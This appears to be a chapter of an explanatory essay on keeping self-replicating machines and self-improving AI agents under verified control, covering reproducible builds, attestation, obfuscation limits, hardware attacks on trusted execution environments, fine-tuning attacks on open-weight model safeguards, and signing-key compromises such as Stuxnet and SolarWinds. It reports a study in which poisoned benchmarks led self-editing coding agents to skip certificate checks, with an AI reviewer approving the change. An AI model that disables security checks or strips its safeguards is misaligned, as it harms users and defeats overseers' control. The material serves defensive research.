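Double-compiling works only if builds are reproducible, meaning that anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. According to Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the Debian, Tails and NixOS projects have put substantial effort into making builds reproducible. They worry that an attacker who controls a build server can add code after everyone has reviewed the source. The byte-for-byte comparison described earlier would reveal the addition.

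Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp in the output. Developers can leave the timestamp out or set it to an agreed value. They also have to record the exact version of every tool. Wheeler and a colleague could not recreate the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, because its developers had not recorded enough about how they built it.

A reproducible build does not stop Thompson's attack by itself, because everyone who uses the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted executable. Someone has to repeat the build with an independent compiler.

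### Machines that never match exactly

For a physical replicator, the independent compiler would be a workshop whose tools no replicator has made. The workshop builds one machine from the signed description, that machine builds another, and inspectors compare the second machine with an ordinary offspring. Nobody seems to have tried this, although Wheeler discusses applying double-compiling to 3-D printers that make many of their own parts.

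The inspectors can compare the contents of the two machines' memories bit for bit. They can measure large mechanical parts and accept differences within a tolerance, as long as no useful change fits inside that tolerance. Electronic chips are much harder to check. Normal chips have small defects, so a strict comparison would reject good ones, while a lenient one could miss a deliberate change. In 2016 researchers demonstrated A2, a sabotaged processor whose malicious circuit can be as small as a single logic gate. A newer X-ray technique may eventually be able to map an entire chip without damaging it.

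Inspectors also need to know what the chip should look like. Wheeler points out that contracts often forbid chip designers from seeing the layout of components they have bought from other companies. A match for one chip doesn't show that another would match, even if a factory made both at the same time.

Checking only a sample of the offspring is not very promising either. If a corrupted parent gives a bad verifier to one offspring in ten, inspectors would need to examine 29 of its offspring to have a 95% chance of finding a bad verifier. In the 24-generation expansion, the ancestor builds 48 offspring, but the average machine has built only one by the end.

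A better approach is for a central factory to supply the verifiers, like the artificial "vitamins" mentioned earlier, so that inspectors have one production line to watch. The parent could still connect a verifier wrongly, but inspectors can see wiring more easily than the inside of a chip.

### Coding agents that pass on a flaw

Some AI agents rewrite the software that surrounds their language model, including its instructions and tools. They attempt a set of test tasks, called a benchmark, change their software based on where they failed, and usually build further on versions that score well. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno investigated whether someone who controls only the benchmark could make later versions write insecure code.

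They tested three published systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own coding instructions, and three language-model reviewers, each with a different prompt, examine every change. In Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent edits another's instructions. None of the three systems changes its underlying model.

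In the main experiment, the poisoned tasks rewarded code that didn't check a website's security certificate. Skipping the check was reasonable on the test servers, but elsewhere it lets an attacker impersonate the website. Roesner and Kohno then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks that neither required nor suggested skipping the check, and ran each task three times.

SICA and Hyperagents skipped the check in all 30 solutions in every poisoned run, while agents that evolved on clean versions of the tasks never skipped it. The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced 30 insecure solutions out of 30 in two runs, but only with one of the three models tested, Qwen3.5-397B, and only after the researchers changed its internal instructions. An attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have changed those instructions.

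The original instructions of the Darwin Gödel Machine discourage changes that help only with particular tasks, which seems to have protected it by accident. Even with the changed instructions, another model, gpt-oss-120b, created an unsafe tool but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created only tools that were safe by default. But under SICA and Hyperagents it wrote insecure code in every solution, so using a stronger model is not a sufficient defence.

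A further experiment used poisoned tasks that encouraged the agents to skip checking a digital signature on web data. The original agents never skipped the check in 48 ordinary attempts. After evolving on the poisoned tasks, the modified Darwin Gödel Machine skipped it in 43 of 48 attempts, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. This is very close to the replicator's problem, because in those solutions a corrupted parent had written a verifier that accepts forgeries.

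Roesner and Kohno tested whether the certificate flaw would persist by letting one contaminated agent from each system evolve further on different benchmarks. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were insecure afterwards.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
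| A general security benchmark with one certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks did not help because they gave no reward for removing the flaw. The general security benchmark did not help either, apparently because its certificate task lacked the wording that triggered the insecure code. The tasks that worked came from people who already knew what the flaw was. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a weaker, conditional form of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool without removing the unsafe one.

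SICA's reviewers had approved the harmful instructions. Roesner and Kohno then added a security reviewer that could veto changes. In the first generation, it approved disabling the check on the grounds that the tests required this. In the next, it insisted on keeping the check, and all the resulting solutions were safe.

These experiments were small and their benchmarks contained only poisoned tasks, so a few bad tasks among many good ones might have less effect. The flaw is also easier to find than Thompson's because it is in instructions and tools that a person can read, and Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code review to catch it. Double-compiling would not catch it, because the flaw is in the agent's source. A signature check on each new version would help only if the signer read the changes and did not approve them just because the scores had improved.

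### A signed history of changes

In a June 2026 paper on what should replace open-source licences for advanced AI, Hatta proposes reproducible builds for systems that improve themselves. Developers would declare all the inputs, including the training data and the hardware. They would also keep a signed, unalterable log of every intermediate version, every change the system makes to its training code, and every dataset it creates for its own use.

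Hatta does not specify how to build the log, but a chain of hashes would work. If mᵢ is the record of change i, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ),

and a signature on hᵢ. Altering an old record changes every later hash, so an outsider who has kept the latest hash will notice. The computer that hosts the agent should write the log and hold the signing key. Otherwise the agent could leave out a change or sign a false record.

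For the contaminated coding agents, such a log would have shown when the harmful instruction appeared and which tasks led to it. Somebody could then have gone back to an earlier version, but they would have had to find out some other way that the instruction was harmful.

An auditor could also repeat the logged changes and check that they produce the same agent. This requires the language model to give the same output each time, which usually slows it down. Hatta reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a small model in 1,000 runs but lost about 61.5% of throughput, and that another group reduced the loss to about 34%. Repeating the changes would detect a false log but not a poisoned benchmark, because the benchmark would produce the same poisoned agent again.

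The system could also change itself in a way that makes later versions impossible to reproduce. Hatta therefore wants every permitted change to preserve reproducibility, but calls this an open research problem and doubts that any architecture proposed so far achieves it. As with the verifier, each version would have to build a successor that still undergoes the check.

### Letting an outsider certify the offspring

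An outsider, rather than the parent, can certify each offspring before it starts work. To do this, the outsider needs to know what a good machine should contain. Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations run the double-compiling test and publish the hashes of matching source and executable code. Hatta similarly proposes that independent bodies rebuild AI systems, or at least rerun them, and publish hashes of the results.

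Attestation then connects those hashes to a particular machine. In a typical version:

1. The outsider sends the new machine a random number that has never been used before.
2. A protected chip in the machine hashes the software and the description that the machine has loaded.
3. The chip signs this hash together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved values. The random number shows that the report is not an old recording.
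5. If everything matches, the outsider supplies something the machine needs in order to start.

The last step should provide something the machine cannot work without, such as a missing part or the key to an encrypted section of its program. If it provided only a signed permit, a corrupted parent could build an offspring that starts without one.

The outsider must also know which public keys belong to genuine chips, and that the chip that answered is inside the machine being checked. Without knowing where the chip is, the outsider could be fooled by a corrupted offspring that forwards the request to an uncorrupted machine and returns that machine's answer.

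The outsider has to trust whoever made the chip. If the parent built it, the chip can report an approved hash no matter what the machine is running, and the parent may have kept a copy of the private key. The chip therefore has to come from a factory outside the population, and that factory's tools need the kind of testing Wheeler describes. The outsider also has to trust that nobody has extracted the key since. Because the chip's report covers only what the chip can hash, someone still has to inspect the offspring's arms, wiring and motors.

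Attestation also needs a connection to the outsider at every birth. About 190 billion machines are born in the last generation of the 24-generation expansion. If each generation took 1,000 seconds, the outsider would have to certify about 190 million machines per second, or the population would have to wait.

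## Protecting the check when someone else holds the machine

Attestation works only while nobody has extracted the private key from a machine's protected chip. A designer may be able to rely on this inside a guarded factory, but a replicator that spreads will eventually belong to someone who wants to remove the check. That owner can open the machine, read its memory, replace parts, interrupt the power at a chosen moment, and try again after a failure.

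Replicators make this work cheaper. If an attack destroys nine specimens out of ten, someone who has to buy each specimen may give up, whereas the owner of a replicator can have it build more. The results of a successful attack can also be copied. Defeating the copy protection on a games console usually alters one console, but removing the verifier from a replicator, and the verifier's plans from the description, gives offspring without verifiers. After 24 generations there would be 2.8 × 10¹¹ of them. The owner could also publish the altered description, and anyone with a machine that accepts it could start another line.

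The designer therefore has to consider the chance that anyone, anywhere, succeeds. Small chances add up, as they do with flaws in approved programs. If a million owners try and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Makers of ordinary devices often give each device its own secret, so that breaking one does not break the rest. This helps little with a replicator if the attacker can copy a design that works without the secret.

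### Forging a signature and skipping the check

Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new text, even after seeing signatures on other texts of their choice. In a replicator, the verifier uses such a scheme in a line like this:

if Verify(public key, H(d), s) then build(d).

Unforgeability covers only the signature calculation between "if" and "then". An owner who controls the machine can delete the condition so that the machine runs build(d) without checking the signature, replace the public key with their own, or feed the description to other equipment that has no verifier. None of this requires a forged signature, so a longer key or a stronger hash would not prevent it.

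Forgeries do happen when a manufacturer implements a signature scheme badly. In a February 2025 case listed in a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An attacker could therefore get malicious microcode accepted. Better cryptography fixes that kind of fault, but to stop an owner from skipping the check, the designer has to hide the decision, protect it physically, or ensure that skipping the check gains the owner nothing.

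### Can a program hide its own check?

Some developers obfuscate their software, rewriting it so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. With perfect obfuscation, an owner could learn nothing from the code beyond what running it reveals, and could not separate the construction routine from the check in front of it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no general method achieves this, a result they first presented in 2001.

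Their definition has three parts. An obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) such that:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially longer and slower than P.
- Anything that someone can efficiently compute from the code of O(P), they could also efficiently compute just by running P on inputs of their choice. Barak and colleagues call this the "virtual black box" property.

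More precisely, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S, which knows the length of P but can only run it, such that

| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1] |

is negligible. The attacker and the simulator each output one bit, so this is a modest requirement.

The proof starts with two programs that cannot both stay hidden. Choose two random secret strings α and β, each k bits long, and define

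C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise;

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only run C and D learns practically nothing. C outputs zero unless they guess α, and D outputs zero unless they supply a program that turns α into β. If k is 128, they will almost certainly see only zeros, so they cannot tell C from a program Z that always outputs zero.

Someone who has the code can give C to D as its input. Obfuscated C still turns α into β, however scrambled its code is, so D outputs 1. With Z in place of C, D outputs 0. Someone with the code can therefore tell C from Z, which they could not do just by running the programs. To get a single program that nobody can obfuscate, Barak and colleagues join C and D with a switch that selects between them. Someone who has the joined program's code can split it and run one half on the other.

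Programs with a fixed input length need an extra step, because the obfuscated C may be too long for D to take as input. D instead gives out the encrypted bits of α and performs single logical operations on encrypted bits. The owner can then run the encrypted bits through C one operation at a time without knowing α, and D checks whether the result is β.

The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, or if the obfuscated program may occasionally give a wrong answer. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends it to programs obfuscated as quantum states. Barak and colleagues also construct an unforgeable signature scheme whose private key anyone can recover from any program that signs with it. A designer who wants each machine to sign its own changes therefore cannot assume that obfuscation will keep the key secret.

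These counterexamples are contrived, and they do not show that an owner can remove every check. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) recounts proofs that black-box obfuscation is possible for some narrow kinds of program. But a designer cannot assume that a general-purpose obfuscator will protect the verifier, and would need a separate argument for their own program.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation adds

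Barak and colleagues suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. The most important is indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

This is easy if efficiency does not matter. As *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) points out, the obfuscator can replace every program with a table of all its outputs, and equivalent programs have identical tables. For a 64-bit input, the table would need 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. Cryptographers published the first efficient candidate in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai based one on well-studied assumptions. "Efficient" is meant in the theoretical sense, and the known constructions are still far too slow to protect a robot's control software.

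Indistinguishability obfuscation is the best possible kind of obfuscation because its output reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same job. Sahai and Waters used it to build many of the applications people had wanted from perfect black boxes. Their method uses "punctured" programs, whose built-in key works for every input except a few chosen ones.

It does not bring back the perfect black box, though. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, showed that the limits on black boxes are stricter if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits. No family of pseudorandom functions then has a perfect black box if the attacker may hold certain related information. Encryption relies on these functions as a basic ingredient, so the problem extends well beyond contrived programs.

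The guarantee is also a poor fit for a replicator, because it only hides which of several equivalent programs the designer wrote. The owner wants a program that is not equivalent, one that builds from unsigned descriptions as well as signed ones.

Even a perfect black box would protect only what happens inside it. If it outputs "approved", the owner can send that signal to the arm themselves. If it outputs motor commands, but only for signed descriptions, the owner can disconnect the box and write a new controller. Writing the controller may be a lot of work, but only one person has to do it.

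### Secure hardware in an attacker's hands

Stronger protection is possible in theory if one part of the machine is tamper-proof, and Goldreich and Ostrovsky had studied software protection on that assumption before the 2001 result. The assumption has often failed in practice. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn warned designers against trusting it in *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* (1996). Attackers were routinely breaking smartcards, including those for pay television. Even a processor that a government signals agency had described as the most secure generally available was vulnerable.

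The recent attacks target trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep a program's memory encrypted and can attest to what is running. Intel sells SGX and TDX, AMD sells SEV-SNP, and Nvidia sells Confidential Computing for its graphics processors. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by Wombatech (2025), all of them came with assurances that nobody could view or alter the protected data, even after taking over the core of the operating system.

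In autumn 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks that work by placing a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Memory protection in SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX, including its attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |

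Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack worked on fully updated machines with trusted status. The attack also defeated a newer AMD protection called Ciphertext Hiding. SecurityWeek notes that the attacker needs physical access to the computer.

SC Media traces the weakness to how these processors encrypt memory. They use AES in XTS mode, which is deterministic, so identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore see when a value repeats, even though they cannot read it directly.

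For a replicator, the most serious loss is that of the attestation keys. TEE.fail showed that someone with extracted keys could run AI workloads without any protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. In the certification scheme from the previous section, an owner with such a key could sign approved reports for corrupted offspring, and the outsider would then supply whatever those offspring needed to start.

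Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies treat physical attacks as outside what these products are meant to prevent. That is defensible for a server in a locked data centre, where the main worry is other people's software, but once a replicator is in a stranger's hands, physical access is the normal situation. Some attacks don't need physical access at all. The timeline by Unmitigated Risk also lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection through software alone.

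A replicator's verifier can avoid the memory connection if it is small enough to work inside one chip. With the hash tree described earlier, it needs very little memory. The owner would have to open the chip to read or change anything inside it, which takes more skill than attaching a device to a memory socket.

Tamper-resistant chips are best at protecting secrets, but a signature verifier holds only a public key. Many secure chips erase their keys when opened, but erasing a public key doesn't stop the owner from leaving the chip out and connecting the motors to another controller. The chip is harder to bypass if it also holds something that construction requires, such as the key to an encrypted part of the description. But the offspring need that key too, so either the parent must be able to pass it on or an outsider must supply it.

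### Safeguards trained into public AI models

Developers who publish an AI model's learned weights also give its design to strangers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month, because nobody can recall the existing copies. Users of such a model can also switch off any filter that runs alongside it.

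For this reason, researchers have tried to build safeguards into the weights. Attackers usually target these safeguards with fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples. Researchers often measure fine-tuning in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using one batch of examples. A handful of steps is enough to undo a model's ordinary training to refuse harmful requests.

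Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that rehearses the attack in advance. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how unsafe the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the training minimises

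λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ).

L₁ measures how unsafe the model is after an attack, E is the average over the simulated attacks, and L₂ measures the loss of ordinary abilities. The two λ's set how much each goal counts.

The choice of L₁ made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction errors, it blocked only the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Training it to make the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about its next word worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step.

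Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model.

Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) re-examined TAR and a second safeguard. Small changes to the tests, such as shuffling the attacker's training data or running the same attack with a different fine-tuning program, made both safeguards much less effective. An attacker might make either change without knowing that it mattered.

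In a broader study, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, some models gave harmful-looking answers but had lost most of their abilities.

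All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR reduced the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from 45% to about 18%, even before any attack. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Some defences worked well against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any model's score below 0.82. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore of little use unless it includes the strength of the attack. Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result in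 independent tests was resistance to several hundred steps.

### Removing a refusal or restoring a missing ability

A model's refusal resembles the line "if valid, proceed" because the attacker only has to change a decision. The withheld knowledge is still in the weights, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that some attacks can draw it out without any further training. If the model never acquired the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it.

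O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9% of the documents. A gentler version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' abilities in unrelated subjects.

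O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing kind of text. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the post-training safeguards used for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

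This is an improvement, but the attack used fairly little compute. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 550 billion in the original training. The experiment does not show what an attacker with a hundred times as much compute could do. The questions also tested factual knowledge related to biological weapons, which is easier to measure than the ability to make one.

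In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested removing individual tokens from training data as well as removing whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest model with tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

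Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning the models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, an "unlearning" method meant to erase knowledge after training. With every method, however, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the size of their original training, and this decline was steeper for RMU.

| Safeguard | Further training it withstood | Main qualification |
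|---|---|---|
| TAR, in its developers' tests | Hundreds of steps | Small changes to the tests made it much less effective |
| Best safeguards in outsiders' tests, according to Casper and colleagues | Several hundred steps | Methods that last longer tend to damage general abilities |
| Filtered documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Fails if the attacker also supplies the missing facts |
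| Filtered tokens (Rathi and Radford) | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Small models, with medicine as a substitute |

When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract along with each question, the models could use it to answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Missing knowledge, like a missing material in a replicator, therefore protects only to the extent that it is hard to find elsewhere.

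Filtering does not always work either. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering gives more durable results for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as rudeness or refusal. They leave open whether it can separate closely linked abilities, such as attacking and defending computers.

This problem is severe for a coding agent that edits itself. Its developer can train it to refuse unsigned changes, but an owner who has the weights can probably train that refusal away. The developer could instead try to leave out the ability to edit code, but then the agent could no longer do its job.

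### Keeping a necessary part away from the owner

Some developers might prefer to give users only part of a model. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this, mainly as temporary steps before a full release:

- **Split deployment.** The user's computer runs some layers of the model, and the developer's server runs the rest. As with a broadcast architecture, the user's part cannot work alone, and the connection adds delay.
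- **Hardware locking.** The model runs only on certified secure hardware. This requires expensive infrastructure, and it inherits any weakness in that hardware, including the kind that TEE.fail exposed.
- **Homomorphic encryption.** The user runs an encrypted model that accepts only inputs encrypted by the developer. Current methods can handle tens of millions of parameters, while the models in the filtering experiments had billions.

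Split deployment is the closest to practical use, but the user can try to reconstruct the layers the developer keeps by studying their outputs. Casper and colleagues say attackers can easily do this when the hidden part is small. Nobody yet knows how quickly reconstruction gets harder as the developer withholds more of the model.

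## Holding the keys and withdrawing approval

An attacker who cannot remove the verifier may be able to get a bad design approved instead. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key on exactly this text, but not that the key's owner did so or that the owner knew what the text contained.

### How harmful software got valid approval

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, spread between Windows computers in search of industrial controllers to sabotage. Its drivers ran with the operating system's own privileges, and its makers signed them with other companies' keys so that Windows would trust them. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates the first signed driver to 25 January 2010. The driver carried the chip maker Realtek's certificate (a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named owner). Verisign revoked the certificate on 16 July, 172 days later and 29 days after an antivirus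 company first reported the worm.

The next day ESET found another driver, signed with a certificate belonging to a company called JMicron, and Verisign revoked the certificate on 22 July. According to ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010), the certificate must have been stolen, because JMicron had signed its genuine drivers with it. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September. Windows had checked the signatures correctly.

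The makers of Flame, a spying program found in May 2012, signed it without stealing a key. Kaspersky's *The Flame* put the number of victims at "probably thousands". The attackers exploited MD5, an old hash function for which people can find two texts with the same hash. A Microsoft licensing service still used MD5 to sign certificates that business customers could request. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same hash, one harmless and one that would let them sign programs. Microsoft signed the harmless one, and the attackers copied its signature to the other, which let them pass off Flame as a Windows update.

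The attackers had to predict every character that Microsoft would sign, including the serial number and the time. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) says that both were predictable. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, estimate that each attempt took about 40,000 processor-core hours, or three days on 560 cores. The Windows verifier did its calculation correctly, but it still accepted MD5 eight years after the first practical break. If the hash is weak, anyone allowed to submit replicator designs for approval could try the same attack. As an extra precaution, the signer can put a random number before each text and then hash the two together.

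In the SolarWinds attack, the owner of the key signed the harmful program. SolarWinds makes Orion, a product for managing computer networks. GAO's *SolarWinds cyberattack demands significant federal and private sector response* identifies the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put a program on the server that compiled Orion. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, it checked every second for a build in progress, replaced one source file before the compiler read it, and restored the original afterwards. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that SolarWinds then signed the compiled program with its legitimate certificate.

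The infected versions came out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* says up to 18,000 customers downloaded them and estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Customers' verifiers worked as designed, and better protection for the key would not have stopped the attack. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate credentials and compares the results, much like the reproducible builds described earlier.

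The closest case to a replicator is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for credentials. If it finds an npm token, which works like a password for publishing, it adds itself to the other packages that the token can update. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September 2025. Later waves were larger:

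- In November 2025 the worm reached 425 packages, according to Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit*.
- On 19 May 2026 attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026). That is one every six seconds.
- In August 2026 a successor called ChainDrop infected 444 packages in 1,381 versions, according to IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’*. The group behind the worm had released its source code in May.

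npm's access check worked as designed, because the worm presented valid tokens. But nobody had decided to approve those versions. In another attack in May 2026, an outsider did not even need to steal a token first. Akamai, an internet security company, explains that the attacker submitted a proposed change to the TanStack project, which triggered an automatic process and left malicious code among its stored build files. Eight hours later a maintainer accepted an ordinary change, and the project's own release process ran the code, which obtained permission to publish.

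### Requiring several signers

A signer can make theft harder by requiring several people to agree. In the simplest arrangement, each person has a separate key and the verifier counts the valid signatures.

The signers can instead split one private key K into shares. To let any three of five people sign, they choose random numbers a₁ and a₂ and define

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x².

A signing key K can be split among several people using a random quadratic curve f, with f(0) = K and all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Person 1 gets f(1), person 2 gets f(2), and so on. Any three of these values are enough to work out the curve, and therefore K, while two reveal nothing about K. With threshold signatures, three people can use their shares to sign without ever putting K together on one computer.

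If the signers hold shares of one private key, the machine checks an ordinary signature and needs only one public key. This suits a replicator because, when somebody leaves, the signers can issue new shares without changing any machine's read-only memory. Separate keys, however, record who approved each design.

The number of people required is a compromise between theft and loss. Suppose that each key or share has a 1% chance of theft in a year and a 1% chance of loss, all independent:

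| Who must sign | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the owners no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of the only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of five people | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| All five people | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Any three of five people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

These figures are too optimistic if the signers rely on the same software. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several signers. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so they all approved a transfer they had not seen. Each signer of a replicator design should compute the hash of the description on a separate computer, preferably with software from a different supplier.

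### Offline keys, separate keys and public logs

Replicators make it easier to keep the approval key offline. Every copy carries the same signature, so the signer may need the key only a few times a year and can otherwise keep it in a safe, on a device that has never been connected to a network. A coding agent that rewrites itself hourly needs approvals too often for this, but its developer could keep a main key offline and use it to authorise a working key that expires soon and covers only minor changes.

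Keys for different purposes should be separate. Microsoft (2012) found that certificates meant only for checking licences could also sign code as Microsoft. On Windows versions before Vista, an attacker could sign code with such a certificate without the MD5 forgery that later versions required. Microsoft then moved licensing to a separate certificate hierarchy that Windows does not trust for signing programs.

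In a replicator, one key could approve complete designs and another could approve updates to, say, a machine's navigation software. The signed text should include its purpose:

s = Sign(private key, H(purpose, d)).

The verifier in front of the fabricator would then accept only signatures made with the design key and marked "design". Otherwise, someone who stole the update key could use it to approve a new machine.

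A separate key for withdrawing approval is also useful. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that in PC firmware, whoever holds a key exchange key can change both the allowed and the forbidden list. A replicator's designer could separate these powers, for example by requiring three people and an offline key to approve a design but letting one person on duty withdraw it at once. Someone who stole the withdrawal key could stop the machines, which might be costly, but could not make them build anything new.

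A public log makes misuse easier to notice. The signer records the hash of every approved design in a log that nobody can alter without being noticed, and verifiers reject any design that lacks proof of being in the log. With a hash tree, the proof for one entry among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a parent can copy it into the offspring along with the signature. If drivers signed with JMicron's key had needed a log entry, the company could have spotted entries it had not made. But somebody has to read the log, and independent observers have to confirm that its operator shows everyone the same version. A log alone would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the entry would have looked like the entry for any other release.

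### Withdrawing a key or a design

To revoke a key or design, the signer publishes a signed list of those that verifiers should refuse from then on. Revoking a key can also withdraw approval from clean products signed with it. After its certificate was revoked on 8 March 2021, SolarWinds had to re-sign and re-release every product that used the certificate. SolarWinds lists clean versions of Orion among the affected products.

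Revocation can also withdraw too little. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* says that the worm's signed driver still loaded without warning after Verisign had revoked the certificate. Revocation only stopped the thieves from signing more programs, and Realtek's and JMicron's genuine drivers also kept working. A replicator's signer can instead withdraw approval from only the bad design by listing its hash, which takes 32 bytes.

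The list only helps if verifiers use it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 111 days after the worm's previous appearance, a version that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases.

A parent can copy its revocation list into each offspring, so no machine has to start with an older list than its parent had. Machines can also pass newer lists to one another, since only the signer can produce a valid one. Ellery and Eiben's lunar replicators could not exchange lists this way, because they are designed not to transmit to each other.

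The list has to reach every copy. If it stops 99.9% of a population, the remaining 0.1% can restore the original number in ten doublings, which takes less than three hours at one doubling every 1,000 seconds.

A machine may receive no messages for a month because nothing has happened, because its antenna is broken, or because someone is jamming the signal. The designer has to decide in advance whether the machine should then continue or stop. An attacker who jams the signal can defeat revocation if the machine continues, or shut down the whole population if machines stop.

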